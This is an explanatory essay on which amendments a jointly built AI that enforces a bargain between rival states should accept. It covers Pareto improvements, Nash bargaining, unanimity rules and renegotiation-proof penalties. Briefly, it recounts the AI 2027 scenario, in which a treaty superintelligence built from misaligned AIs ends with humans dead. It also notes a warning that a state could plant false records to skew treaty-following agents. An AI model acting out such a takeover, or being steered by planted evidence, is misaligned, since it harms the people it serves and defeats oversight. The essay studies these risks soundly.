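# Mutual Gains and Transfers: Which Amendments Should an AI Accept to a Bargain It Upholds?

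## The bargain, the AI that upholds it, and two kinds of amendment

Parties who would otherwise build rival AI systems, such as states, companies or members of a household, can instead build one system together and agree beforehand on what it will pursue. Each is a principal, a party whose interests the shared AI exists to serve. The original terms of their deal set the AI's goals and each principal's share of what it produces. If the principals also have the AI carry out the deal and decide whether any later change to it takes effect, it becomes a guarantor AI.

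After the principals sign the bargain, one may grow much stronger than the others and ask for new terms, or somebody may find a method that would give everyone more. One candidate rule for the guarantor AI is to accept an amendment that leaves no principal worse off and refuse one that moves shares to stronger principals. No single author has proposed the whole rule. Its parts come from game theory, the economics of contracts and constitutions, and recent writing on how AI systems could hold states to their agreements.

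### Why rivals would bind themselves to one machine

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, starts from two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI together. If they cannot agree on its policy, each falls back on its own machine, which would likely start an arms race and leave both with less time to make their systems safe. In the domestic version, a couple buys a household robot and must settle what it does when their commands conflict. Critch has the players choose the machine's policy at the outset, but requests for amendment come from principals who are still around afterward. A closely related paper, *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), leaves to future work the case in which principals keep some active control after the system exists, and adds that in real life they usually do stick around.

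Parties have a particular reason to sign early, while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a case in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will win a decisive advantage and control 10,000 units, the other will drop to 1, and both think the odds are even. With a deal, each gets 5,000. Suppose both care about the order of magnitude of what they hold, so that going from 10 to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble then gives each side an even chance of four orders of magnitude or none. That averages to two, so the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, one-fiftieth of what the deal offers. With these numbers, both sides prefer an even split to the race as long as each has at least roughly an 8 percent chance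 of winning it.

If one side later becomes confident that it could take most of the resources by breaking the deal, it will have a strong selfish reason to do so, and great powers have no court above them to stop it. Forethought considers one remedy, in which each side commits itself through AI systems that enforce the terms even against the party that built them. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, proposes a more modest design in which each state's agents obey their own government except where an order would breach a designated treaty. Part of the motive is that states lagging in AI may doubt any promise to share the benefits, because the leader could go back on it as the gap widened.

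The scenario AI 2027 goes furthest toward a single guarantor. The two powers design a new superintelligence together, one that carries out a compromise between them or always obeys their treaty, and it gradually replaces each side's existing systems. If one side defects when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight that 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as its rival. The plan fails in the scenario because the new AI embodies a compromise between the two countries' misaligned AIs, and the humans who celebrated the treaty end up dead. A guarantor AI is only worth having if its builders can make it faithful to the terms they wrote, and asking which amendments it should accept presupposes that they have.

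All of these designs mainly defend against breach. A principal that openly asks for new terms and abides by the answer does not breach the bargain, but the AI still needs a way to decide how to answer.

### Utility, feasible outcomes and the Nash solution

Suppose two equally strong countries, North and South, build an AI to divide 100 units of resources between them each year, and they agree on half each. We write this outcome as (50, 50), with North's figure first.

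Judging whether a change is good or bad for a country requires a measure of how well off the country is. The usual measure is utility, which the mathematician John Nash made the basis of the modern theory of bargaining. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assigns a number to each prospect a person might face. A preferred prospect always gets a higher number, and a gamble gets the average of its prizes' numbers, weighted by their chances. In Nash's example, a Mr. Smith will receive either a Buick or a Cadillac on the toss of a coin, and the utility of this prospect is exactly halfway between the utilities of a certain Buick and a certain Cadillac. The scale is arbitrary, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, because multiplying all of Smith's numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change what they express. So ten points of Smith's utility can't be compared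 with ten points of someone else's.

North and South each get a payoff equal to the number of units they receive, so both are indifferent to risk and value 50 units for certain the same as a coin toss between 100 and nothing. Real states are presumably more cautious, as are the two powers in Forethought's case, but this simplification makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that the principals could reach by agreement. For North and South, it includes (50, 50), (90, 10), and wasteful outcomes such as (30, 30), which leaves 40 units unused. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no feasible alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. The Pareto optimal outcomes form the Pareto frontier, which here is the line of all divisions that use the full 100 units. It includes (99, 1) as well as (50, 50), so an outcome can be on the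 frontier without being fair.

Critch proves that, for any machine that serves two players, the Pareto optimal policies are those that maximize some weighted sum of the players' expected utilities, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. This suggests writing a bargain as a pair of weights, but weights alone are not enough in the North and South case. With equal weights, every full division of the 100 units scores the same, and with unequal weights, the AI would give everything to the favored country. The original terms therefore have to state each country's share.

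Game theorists call the result of failed negotiations the disagreement point. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives the example of a country negotiating its entry into the European Union and the tariff it will charge on European imports. If the talks fail, the country does not join and the old tariff stays. For a bargain already in force, the equivalent is the breakdown outcome, which is what each principal would get if the bargain collapsed. A principal's own payoff in that outcome is their outside option. Kıbrıs points out that any negotiator can cause disagreement alone, because an agreement needs everyone's consent.

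Given a feasible set and a disagreement point, where will rational bargainers settle? Nash laid down a few conditions that a reasonable answer should meet:

- The parties do not settle on an outcome when another would be better for both.
- If their situations are exactly symmetrical, they gain equally.
- Changing the arbitrary scale of someone's utility does not change the deal.
- If they would choose some outcome from a large set of options, they would still choose it from a smaller set that contains it.

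Only the Nash bargaining solution satisfies all four. It is the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

A short proof shows why those conditions select the outcome with the largest product of gains. We can choose the utility scales so that disagreement is (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have gains that sum to more than 2, because some lottery between that outcome and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetrical region bounded by the line on which the gains sum to 2. In that region, symmetry and the absence of waste leave (1, 1) as the only possible answer. Since (1, 1) is also in the feasible set, the fourth condition makes it the answer there too.

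Nash notes at the end of the paper that when both sides value money (or units) in direct proportion to its amount, the solution gives each bargainer the same profit. They split evenly whatever the deal adds to their outside options. Suppose that if North and South had failed to agree at the time of signing, each would have been left with the same amount d. The product of their gains is then (x − d)(100 − x − d), where x is North's share. For any d below 50, this product is largest at x = 50, so the original terms are what Nash's theory gives for two equals.

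Kıbrıs notes that such a solution can be read as a prediction of what real negotiators will agree to, as Nash read it, or as a prescription of the sort an arbitrator would make. A guarantor AI may want to know what terms North and South would agree to if they started again, and it also has to decide whether that is a reason to give them those terms.

### North grows stronger

Years later, North is much stronger than South. If the bargain collapsed, North would seize 70 units, South would keep 10, and the struggle would destroy the remaining 20, so the breakdown outcome is (70, 10). The AI is still delivering (50, 50).

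The AI receives three proposals. The first adopts a better method of production that raises the yearly total from 100 to 120, and gives each country 60. The second leaves production as it is and gives North 80 and South 20. The third adopts the better method and gives North 80 and South 40. The table compares each proposal with the original terms.

| Proposal (North, South) | Total | Change for North | Change for South | Kind of amendment |
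|---|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 60) | 120 | +10 | +10 | Pareto-improving |
| (80, 20) | 100 | +30 | −30 | Redistributive |
| (80, 40) | 120 | +30 | −10 | Mixed |

A Pareto-improving amendment leaves no principal worse off and makes at least one better off. The proposal of (60, 60) qualifies, as would (70, 50) or (50, 70), since neither country falls below the 50 it already has. The total gain an amendment creates is the surplus, here 20 units, and how to divide it is a separate dispute. Research on conflict between AI systems has a related idea, the safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies the term to changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were, and counts it as an advantage that such changes need not shift bargaining power. Similarly, South can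 welcome the first proposal without asking how strong North has become.

A redistributive amendment gives one principal more by giving another less than before. Because the total stays at 100 units, the 30 units North gains under (80, 20) must come from South.

The mixed amendment is awkward because it enlarges the total and also takes something from one principal. The world has 20 more units under (80, 40) than under the original terms, and a judge who cared only about the sum would rank it level with (60, 60). But South would give up 10 units a year. The new method does not require this, because North could adopt it, leave South its 50 and keep 70. North's proposal combines a gain that everyone could share with a transfer that only North wants, and North asks for a single yes or no to both.

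The labels follow from simple arithmetic, provided that we measure from the original terms. Now suppose that North and South threw out their agreement and bargained again from scratch, with (70, 10) as the disagreement point. They would have 100 units to divide if they agreed and 80 if they fought, so agreement adds 20 units. Nash's solution maximizes (x − 70)(y − 10) subject to x + y = 100, which splits the 20 evenly: North gets 70 + 10 = 80 and South gets 10 + 10 = 20. The product of the gains is 10 × 10 = 100, and moving five units either way, to (75, 25) or (85, 15), lowers it to 75. This calculation treats units as utility. If both countries valued resources logarithmically, like the powers in Forethought's case, the solution would move only to about (81, 19).

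The redistributive proposal, (80, 20), is therefore exactly the deal that the standard theory of bargaining assigns to two parties in North's and South's present positions. Both countries prefer it to breakdown, since North gets 80 instead of 70 and South gets 20 instead of 10. North would prefer breakdown to (60, 60), because it could get 70 by fighting. If the better method works only while the shared AI is running, so that breakdown still means (70, 10), then (80, 40) also leaves both countries better off than breakdown, North by 10 and South by 30.

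An amendment's baseline is the situation it is compared with, and a rule against making anyone worse off is undefined until someone chooses a baseline. North will say that the old terms reflect a balance of power that no longer exists, and South can answer that (70, 10) describes a collapse the AI was built to prevent. Much depends on whether North's threat to walk away is real. In Nash's setting either party can walk away, but a guarantor AI that controls enough of both countries' resources might make that impossible for North. If the AI controls less than that, South's 50 units are already at risk whatever it decides about amendments.

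If South had to choose between 20 units and a war that would leave it with 10, it would agree to take the 20. The AI would then have three requests to amend the bargain. Both principals support the first, but South does so under pressure. The second gives each of them 10 more than they have now. The third makes the total larger but South poorer. Which should the AI let through?

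## The case for accepting mutual gains and refusing transfers

Under a rule against losses, the AI would accept only the one request of the three that gives North and South 60 units each. Let bᵢ be principal i's payoff at the baseline and uᵢ(A) its payoff under amendment A. The AI puts A into effect only if uᵢ(A) ≥ bᵢ for every principal i. For now, the baseline is the original terms, (50, 50).

The rule accepts an amendment that helps one principal and leaves the other no worse off, so an amendment to (70, 50) passes even though North takes the whole gain. It also compares each principal's utility only with that principal's own utility before the amendment, so the utilities don't need a common scale. The AI never has to decide whether ten more points for North outweigh ten fewer for South.

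The AI refuses the mixed proposal of (80, 40), but it can offer to adopt the better method under any division that leaves each country at least 50. If the principals can pass units to each other without waste, any amendment that raises the total has a version that compensates the loser. The (80, 20) proposal has no such version, because returning South's 30 units puts both countries back where they began. Some gains are harder to share. If North gained prestige, for example, it might have nothing suitable to give South, and the rule would then block a change that does more good than harm.

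### Consent or calculation

The AI could apply this test through consent, giving each principal a veto and treating an amendment as harmless if nobody vetoes it. Or it could estimate the payoffs itself and refuse any amendment that would leave a principal below the baseline, even if that principal has agreed.

Economists have often treated a change that harms nobody as the same thing as a change that everyone agrees to. The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock do so in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They judge whether people are better off by the preferences their behavior reveals, so only unanimous agreement can establish that a change harms nobody. An expert may propose a change as presumably good for everyone, but that is a hypothesis to be tested by a vote.

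The two methods give different answers for North and South. A pure veto rule allows (80, 20) if North threatens to break the bargain, because South would rather consent than fight. An AI that does its own calculation from the original terms refuses, because South would lose 30 units.

Holdouts produce the opposite mismatch. South might veto (60, 60) in the hope of getting 65, or veto (70, 50) because it resents North taking the whole gain. Neither amendment would leave South worse off, so an AI relying on calculation would approve both.

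The AI can also get its figures wrong. For example, the better method might close an industry that employs a whole region of South, a harm that South's government knows about but the AI's estimate omits. With a veto, South could block the change. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock observe that a group can avoid bargaining by letting one person decide for everybody, but its members then risk decisions that hurt them. An AI that relies on its own calculation is in that person's position. The rule narrows the AI's discretion but doesn't protect against bad estimates.

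The AI could require both conditions, accepting an amendment only if no principal objects and the AI itself finds that no principal loses. That would protect South from North's threats and from the AI's errors. It would also let South block good changes to get better terms, and the harm from that depends on how often principals do it.

### Unanimity, from taxes to constitutions

The rule's main ancestor is a proposal about taxation that the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell published in 1896. *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas, 2023) describes his argument that parliaments lose sight of whether each group gets its money's worth when they decide on spending and taxes separately. Wicksell therefore wanted them to consider each project together with the division of its cost. If a project is worth more than it costs, some division will leave every party better off, so all of them can approve it. Wicksell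 considered the failure to find such a division the only possible proof that a project isn't worth its cost.

In these terms, (80, 40) is a good project with an unacceptable division. South objects to the division, and the AI's counteroffer separates it from the project.

Thomas reports that Wicksell accepted approximate unanimity, or a veto for minorities, as a reasonable substitute for strict unanimity, and that he counted obstruction by a minority with a veto among the sources of political injustice. Approximate unanimity is impossible in a bargain between two principals, because any rule requiring less than full agreement would let one of them decide alone.

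Buchanan began working on Wicksell's idea in 1949, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, and later extended it with Tullock to the choice of constitutions. They imagine someone choosing a voting rule without knowing which side of future votes they will be on. Other people's decisions may hurt this person, but *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, also from the 1962 book, puts the expected harm at zero when everyone must consent. However, reaching agreement takes more time and effort as more people have to agree. If it took none, a rational person would always choose unanimity.

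*The Rule of Unanimity* illustrates this with an oil field where many owners hold drilling rights. One owner, with more modern equipment than most, wants a limit on total drilling because all the wells draw on the same pool. But this owner would lose out if a majority set quotas that suit older equipment, and only a veto removes that risk.

Buchanan and Tullock also treat the unanimity test and the compensation test as identical, because by compensation they mean whatever payment secures agreement. In their example of a smoking factory, the collective scheme taxes the residents whose property the smoke damages and uses the money to compensate the factory's owners for installing equipment to reduce it. The victims pay the polluter because the test takes the existing smoke as its starting point. Likewise, a guarantor AI that applies this test requires the other principals to compensate a principal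 for giving up anything the baseline provides.

Buchanan and Tullock argue that the cost of reaching agreement is the only good reason to depart from unanimity. That cost should be lower when there are few principals and an AI can search on their behalf for versions of an amendment that compensate whoever would lose, though a stubborn negotiator can still waste a lot of time. Buchanan and Tullock add that people may unanimously choose a less demanding rule for later decisions. If North and South had originally agreed to reset their shares by a formula every ten years, a change under that formula would be part of the deal, even for the country that lost by it. So the no-loss rule makes most sense as a default for cases that the original terms do not settle.

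Buchanan's later book *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) gives a reason for measuring losses from the terms in force. "We start from here," he writes in the chapter *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*. He denies that this defends existing arrangements, which almost everyone would like to change in some respect. Critics have replied that it favors whoever did well out of the past. Buchanan argues that an enforcer can enforce only the rights that already exist, and that anyone who wants to impose a different set has to explain who authorized them. If an outside power can take half of what a person owns whenever it decides to, he doubts that the person really owned it. By the same reasoning, if the AI could move 30 units from South to North on its own judgment, South never had a right to 50.

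Buchanan does expect people to give up rights voluntarily, and his example reverses the one with North and South. A and B would get 10 and 2 units under anarchy, so they make peace and get 15 and 7. Years later, A comes to think that anarchy would now leave them with 6 each. Worried that B will break the agreement, A may willingly accept a new division of 13 and 9.

An AI that went by consent would approve this. An AI that compared the change with the original terms would refuse because A loses 2 units, unless it valued A's 15 at less than 15 because A might not receive it. Buchanan says that in a larger community with a separate enforcer, A has no reason to concede anything while A trusts the enforcer to uphold the original shares. So a reliable guarantor AI would remove most of the pressure for such concessions. But it would have to stay reliable as power shifted, and Buchanan thought enforcement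 would get harder as rights moved further from what people could expect to win in a new negotiation.

### Insurance that lasts until the loss

Forethought compares early agreements between great powers to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract made before lightning strikes the house, but not from one made afterward. If the insurer could rewrite the contract after the strike, it would give the owner no protection.

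The same holds for the deal between the United States and China in Forethought's example. The deal gives each side 5,000 units, while a race at even odds is worth only 100 to each. Economists call those 100 units the race's certainty equivalent. For a side whose chance of winning is p, the certainty equivalent is 10 to the power 4p, since winning brings 10,000 times as much as losing.

Suppose the two sides sign the equal split, one then wins its decisive advantage, and the AI rewrites the terms to match what each could get by breaking the deal. The winner takes 10,000 and the loser gets 1. On the day of signing, each side has an even chance of either result, which is the gamble they were trying to avoid, so the deal is worth 100 units to each, the same as no deal.

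Less is lost if the AI changes the terms before anyone has won. The table assumes that the odds start even and are equally likely to swing toward either side. When the odds reach the stated level, the AI resets the shares once to Nash's solution for the new odds.

| When the AI resets the shares | New shares (stronger, weaker) | Value of the deal to each side at signing |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5,000 and 5,000 | 5,000 |
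| One side has a 90 percent chance of winning | about 8,850 and 1,150 | about 3,200 |
| One side has a 99 percent chance of winning | about 9,850 and 150 | about 1,200 |
| One side has won | 10,000 and 1 | 100 |

The insurance argument is therefore very strong against a clear winner who wants to reopen the deal, and weaker against a modest adjustment along the way. The table also leaves out that if both sides know their shares will follow their strength, they have a reason to race for the better position. Forethought sees this danger in agreements that the parties renegotiate in stages.

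The argument also depends on how the principals feel about risk, and North and South are indifferent to it. Suppose that when they signed, each had an even chance of becoming the stronger country. If the AI refuses transfers, each gets 50 for certain. If the AI lets the stronger country move the division to (80, 20), each has an even chance of 80 or 20, which averages 50. Ignoring the losses from a race, they would have had no preference between the two rules before they knew who would be stronger. If they valued units logarithmically, the division would move to about (81, 19), and each would value that gamble the same as about 39 units for certain. The insurance argument for refusing transfers therefore depends on the parties being cautious, as most governments probably are when they could otherwise lose nearly everything.

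Forethought's figures also show why South could not wait and bargain for protection later. The gain from a deal, which is the 10,000 units minus both sides' certainty equivalents, is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, and 879 at 99 percent. On average, waiting makes it smaller. Forethought concludes that even a side that is already behind should want to sign early, and could offer the leader a somewhat larger share in return. The original terms would then be unequal, and the no-loss rule would protect the unequal shares as firmly as equal ones.

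### Change without reopening the division

An AI that refused every amendment would protect South as well as the no-loss rule does, but once somebody found the better method, it would forgo 20 units a year that the rule would allow. The rule also makes it safer for the weaker side to consider the stronger side's proposals.

Wicksell expected this effect to be large. Thomas quotes his prediction that the state would take on more activities under voluntary consent, because much of the bitter opposition to useful public institutions would disappear once people were certain they would never pay more than their own representatives had accepted. Buchanan, the best-known heir to Wicksell's unanimity principle, did not expect this. Wicksell's prediction is about politics, not AI, but it suggests that a guarantee against losses can make parties more willing to change things.

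The rule also helps with Forethought's main worry about early agreements, that the parties will make huge commitments before they understand them. If North and South discover that a clause harms both of them, they can drop it. They can't use the rule to correct a mistake that harmed one country and benefited the other, because the country that benefited would lose from the correction. For mistakes like that, Forethought suggests that the parties agree in advance to let a future AI model void the deal if it was poorly conceived. The test would be whether a party had seriously misjudged the terms given what anyone could have known at the time, so regret about how things turned out would not be enough. North's complaint is that it would now do better outside the bargain, so such a clause shouldn't help it.

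### Amendment in proposals for AI-enforced agreements

The proposals that come closest to giving an AI this role are mostly about preventing breach. In Forethought's most ambitious one, the rival powers would together build an enforcer, an impartial AI-controlled military strong enough to deter either side and bound to uphold the terms. States have never been able to create such a force because whoever captured it would control everyone else. Forethought thinks AI could change this if the two sides jointly designed the enforcer's motivations, so that both could check them and neither could tamper with them. This enforcer is nearly a guarantor AI as defined here, but the proposal gives no rule for what it should do when one power asks for new terms.

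Forethought also proposes self-commitment, in which a government would install the terms in AI-controlled systems that could damage its own side badly enough to make defection unattractive, and would let the other side inspect them. This proposal has no amendment rule either. The systems must be able to distinguish an agreed change from a breach, or they will punish North and South for adopting the better method.

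*Treaty-Following AI* lists provisions for review, amendment and withdrawal among the ordinary parts of a treaty. It leaves their content to the states and describes its framework as agnostic about what treaties should contain. Under this design, an amendment gets its force from the states' agreement to it, so the test is whether they consented. If South signed (80, 20) to avoid a war, its own agents would probably carry out the new division.

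The article leaves open when a treaty should allow amendments that bind only some of the parties. It expects AI agents to handle such amendments as long as each state's agents know which version applies to that state. That could work for rules of conduct, such as a ban on attacking certain networks, but it cannot work for shares of a single total. If North's agents applied a version that gave North 80 of the 100 units while South's agents applied one that gave South 50, together they would be trying to hand out 130 units.

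The meaning of a treaty's terms can also change without a formal amendment. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties' rules of interpretation as one option for these agents. Under those rules, an interpreter must consider later agreements between the parties and how they have applied the treaty in practice, so the agents would need an up-to-date record of both. The article warns that a state could plant false evidence of past practice to skew how the agents read the text, and suggests that they rely only on authenticated records. North could plant such evidence to gain through interpretation what it could not gain by proposing an amendment, so an AI that checks amendments for losses would also have to check new readings of the existing terms.

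## What the theory of renegotiation-proof agreements shows

An AI that accepts every change that harms nobody will sometimes let a cheater go unpunished. Suppose the original terms require the AI to stop production for a year if either country cheats. North cheats, so both countries face a year with nothing, and North asks the AI to cancel the penalty. South would rather have its 50 units than none, so canceling leaves nobody worse off and the AI allows it. If North could predict this, the penalty never gave it a reason to comply.

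Game theorists worked on this problem in the 1980s. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Farrell and Maskin set out definitions that researchers still use. They imagine two players who meet repeatedly, have no outside enforcer, and can talk after every meeting.

### Threats that the parties can talk away

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game round after round and remember what has happened. Farrell and Maskin's first example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. The table gives the payoffs for one round, with player 1's first.

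| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player could do better by changing only their own choice.

When the game repeats, the players can threaten each other. How well a threat works depends on how much they care about the future. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures this: a payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now. A stream of payoffs g₁, g₂, g₃, … is worth (1 − δ)(g₁ + δg₂ + δ²g₃ + …). The factor (1 − δ) turns the total into an average, so getting 2 in every round is worth 2.

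Suppose both players promise to cooperate until somebody defects, and then to defect forever. A player who defects first gets 3 once and 0 from then on, which is worth 3(1 − δ), while a player who keeps cooperating gets 2. The threat therefore deters anyone whose δ is at least 1/3.

It also passes the usual test of a credible threat, subgame perfection. A pair of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only their own strategy after any history, even one they never expect to see. Once both expect endless defection, a player who cooperated alone would get −1 instead of 0, so neither abandons the punishment.

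Farrell and Maskin object that this test covers only a player who backs out alone. After someone cheats, both players face 0 forever and would prefer to go back to 2, so the victim might well propose to overlook the offense. But a player who expects forgiveness can cheat for 3 and then collect 2 in every later round, so the threat no longer deters anyone. Farrell and Maskin add that players who believe they can sustain cooperation have no reason to give it up just because one of them cheated once.

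Ray (2006), in lecture notes also called *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, gives an example that quantifies this. Two players meet twice, and each time they can get 4 each, 3 each or 1 each. A player who cheats on the arrangement that gives 4 each gets 5 instead. The other two arrangements are Nash equilibria, so nobody gains by cheating on them. The players could plan to take 4 in the first meeting, followed by 3 if neither cheated and 1 if somebody did. Cheating would then gain a player 1 in the first meeting and lose 2 in the second, so neither would cheat and each would get 7 in total. But if they can talk again before the second meeting, they won't settle for 1 when both could have 3. Without that threat they can't sustain the 4 either, so each gets 3 in both meetings, for a total of 6, which is 1 less than if they couldn't renegotiate.

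### Two tests

Farrell and Maskin turn the objection into a test. A subgame-perfect equilibrium of a repeated game prescribes how the players will continue after any history, and each such continuation is called a continuation equilibrium. The equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuation equilibria is better for both players than another. An equilibrium that relies on the threat of endless defection fails the test because it prescribes cooperation (worth 2 to each player) after some histories and endless defection (worth 0) after others.

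The weak test only compares an agreement's continuations with one another, so it can approve an agreement that is bad for both players. For example, two players who defect in every round, whatever happens, pass because their strategies have only one continuation. An equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and none of its continuations is worse for both players than another equilibrium that passes the weak test. Constant defection fails this strong test if the players are patient, because they can both do better in such an equilibrium. In some games, no equilibrium passes the strong test. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, report little dispute about the weak test as a minimum requirement, but some disagreement about how to strengthen it.

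### Penance

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can pass both tests if the players choose a different punishment. After player 1 cheats, player 1 has to cooperate for one round while player 2 defects, and then both return to cooperating. If player 1 refuses, the punishment starts again.

During the penance, player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 3. Player 2 prefers this to the 2 that immediate forgiveness would bring, so the players cannot agree to skip it. For player 1, the penance and the cooperation that follows are worth −(1 − δ) + 2δ = 3δ − 1, which is 1.7 when δ = 0.9. Refusing the penance and starting it a round later would be worth 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.53, so player 1 goes through with it. Cheating would be worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.83, less than the 2 from continued cooperation. Both conditions hold whenever δ is at least 1/3, which is also the threshold at which the threat of endless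 defection sustains cooperation, so in this game the players lose nothing by being free to renegotiate.

In early notes on their theory, Farrell and Maskin claimed that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was not renegotiation-proof. The economist Eric van Damme showed that it was, and they acknowledged this in a published reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989).

Their Theorem 1 says when this kind of punishment is available. Take an agreement that gives the players average payoffs v₁ and v₂, each above what that player could secure whatever the other did. Let a¹ be the pair of actions that the players use to punish player 1, and a² the pair that they use to punish player 2. Write gⱼ(aⁱ) for what the injured player j gets in a round of punishing player i. Write cᵢ(aⁱ) for the most that the offender i could get in that round by resisting. The agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof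 for all δ close enough to 1 if, for each player i and the other player j,

cᵢ(aⁱ) < vᵢ and gⱼ(aⁱ) ≥ vⱼ.

In words, the punishment must leave the offender worse off than the agreement would, even if the offender resists as well as it can, and must leave the injured player at least as well off. The players repeat the punishment for enough rounds to outweigh the gain from cheating, then return to the agreement. Throughout the punishment the injured player expects at least vⱼ, so the players never both want to end it early.

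The converse of the theorem nearly holds too, because any weakly renegotiation-proof agreement must meet the same conditions, with the first inequality relaxed to ≤. In the continuation that is worst for the offender, the injured player must get at least vⱼ, or both players would rather return to the agreement. The first round of that continuation must also give the injured player at least vⱼ. Otherwise the injured player would do better from the second round on, the offender would do no worse, and the players could agree to skip the first round.

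In the prisoner's dilemma, the penance gives the injured player 3, and an offender who resists it gets 0. Any agreement that gives both players more than 0 gives each of them less than 3, so it passes the weak test, however unequal it is.

One step of Farrell and Maskin's proof can fail when no single pair of actions produces the agreed payoffs and the players have to mix several. The step assumes that players can reach the required mixture by randomizing independently, but in some games they have to coordinate their randomization. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, gave a counterexample with two actions per player, repaired the proof, and concluded that the theorem's conditions still stood. The published version, by Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), proves the result under slightly more demanding conditions. The mistake doesn't affect cooperation in the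 prisoner's dilemma, since a single pair of actions yields (2, 2).

### How unequal an agreement can be

Punishing someone usually involves a greater loss than it does in the prisoner's dilemma. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that secretly share a market. In their Cournot duopoly, each firm decides how much to produce, production is free, and the price is 2 minus total output. The firms earn the most together by producing 1 unit between them, which sells at a price of 1 for a total profit of 1. Suppose firm 1's share of this profit is s, and firm 2's is 1 − s.

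If firm 1 cheats, firm 2 can punish it by flooding the market while firm 1 stays out. If firm 2 produces q, firm 1 could earn at most (2 − q)²/4 by coming back in. To hold this down to s, firm 2 has to produce 2 − 2√s, which earns it 4√s − 4s. Firm 2 will insist on the punishment only if this is at least its usual profit of 1 − s. The condition simplifies to (3√s − 1)(1 − √s) ≥ 0, so s must be at least 1/9. The theorem's inequality is strict, so an agreement that gives either firm exactly 1/9 also fails.

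If firm 1 gets 4 percent of the profit, for example, it is almost impossible to punish. To punish it, firm 2 would have to produce 1.6 units and sell them at 0.4, earning 0.64 instead of its usual 0.96, so it would rather forgive. Patient firms that could not renegotiate could sustain any split that left both with some profit.

The range narrows further if the punishment must not waste any profit. Firm 2 can then produce only 1 unit, and firm 1 could earn 1/4 by producing again. Each firm's share must therefore lie between 1/4 and 3/4, and Farrell and Maskin show that the strong test imposes the same limits when firms are patient.

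Renegotiation restricts unequal splits even more in a Bertrand duopoly, where firms set prices and customers buy from the cheaper one. A firm can slightly undercut any fixed price that earns its rival a profit, so a firm can punish its rival profitably only by choosing its prices at random. Each firm then needs more than about 0.318 of the total profit, and no equilibrium passes the strong test for all sufficiently patient firms. This limit depends on firms being able to undercut each other by arbitrarily small amounts. *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies* (Andersson and Wengström, 2007) finds that the weak test rules out no relevant outcome when prices move in discrete steps.

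Kivinen and Kuzmics find a similar limit when an expert advises a decision-maker, such as a senior official advising a politician who can't dismiss the official. The politician could threaten never to listen again after a lie, but carrying out the threat would hurt both of them, so they would soon renegotiate. The threat can secure the politician's best outcome if renegotiation is impossible, but otherwise the politician has to settle for less and sometimes choose policies that partly suit the official.

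In a few games, renegotiation rules out cooperation altogether. One is a version of stone-paper-scissors in which both players lose when they make the same choice. But *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proves that in almost every two-player game, sufficiently patient players have at least one agreement that wastes nothing and passes the weak test.

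### Which penalties a guarantor AI would waive

A guarantor AI can carry out a penalty even when nobody wants it any more. The no-loss rule removes that advantage. Suppose that North secretly diverts 20 of South's units one year, so that the division is (70, 30) instead of (50, 50). The AI finds out, and the original terms prescribe a penalty for the following year. For four possible penalties, the table shows how much North gains or loses over the two years, compared with not cheating, if the AI carries out the penalty and if it accepts an amendment.

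| Penalty (North, South) | North's net result if the AI carries it out | An amendment that passes the no-loss test | North's net result after the amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all production: (0, 0) | −30 | (50, 50) | +20 |
| Withhold North's share: (0, 50) | −30 | (50, 50) | +20 |
| Pay South 10 extra and waste 30: (10, 60) | −20 | (40, 60) | +10 |
| Move 30 units to South: (20, 80) | −10 | None that helps North | −10 |

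Moving 30 units to South is the mildest penalty on paper, but the only one that reliably makes cheating unprofitable. Stopping production is like endless defection, because both countries would want to end it. The transfer is like the penance, because South would lose 30 units by waiving it.

Withholding North's share would satisfy Farrell and Maskin's condition, which requires only that the injured party do no worse than under the agreement. Under their definition, one outcome dominates another only if both players prefer it. The no-loss rule allows more amendments, because it is enough for one principal to gain if the other doesn't lose. South gets 50 either way, so the AI has no ground for refusing to restore North's share. A penalty survives this rule only if it benefits the injured party.

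Any penalty that leaves units unused, even one that pays the injured party, gives the principals something to share by canceling it. Under (10, 60), South would refuse a full pardon because it would lose 10 units, but both countries could accept a settlement that shares out the 30 wasted units. If North gets all 30, it loses only 10 units for cheating that gained it 20.

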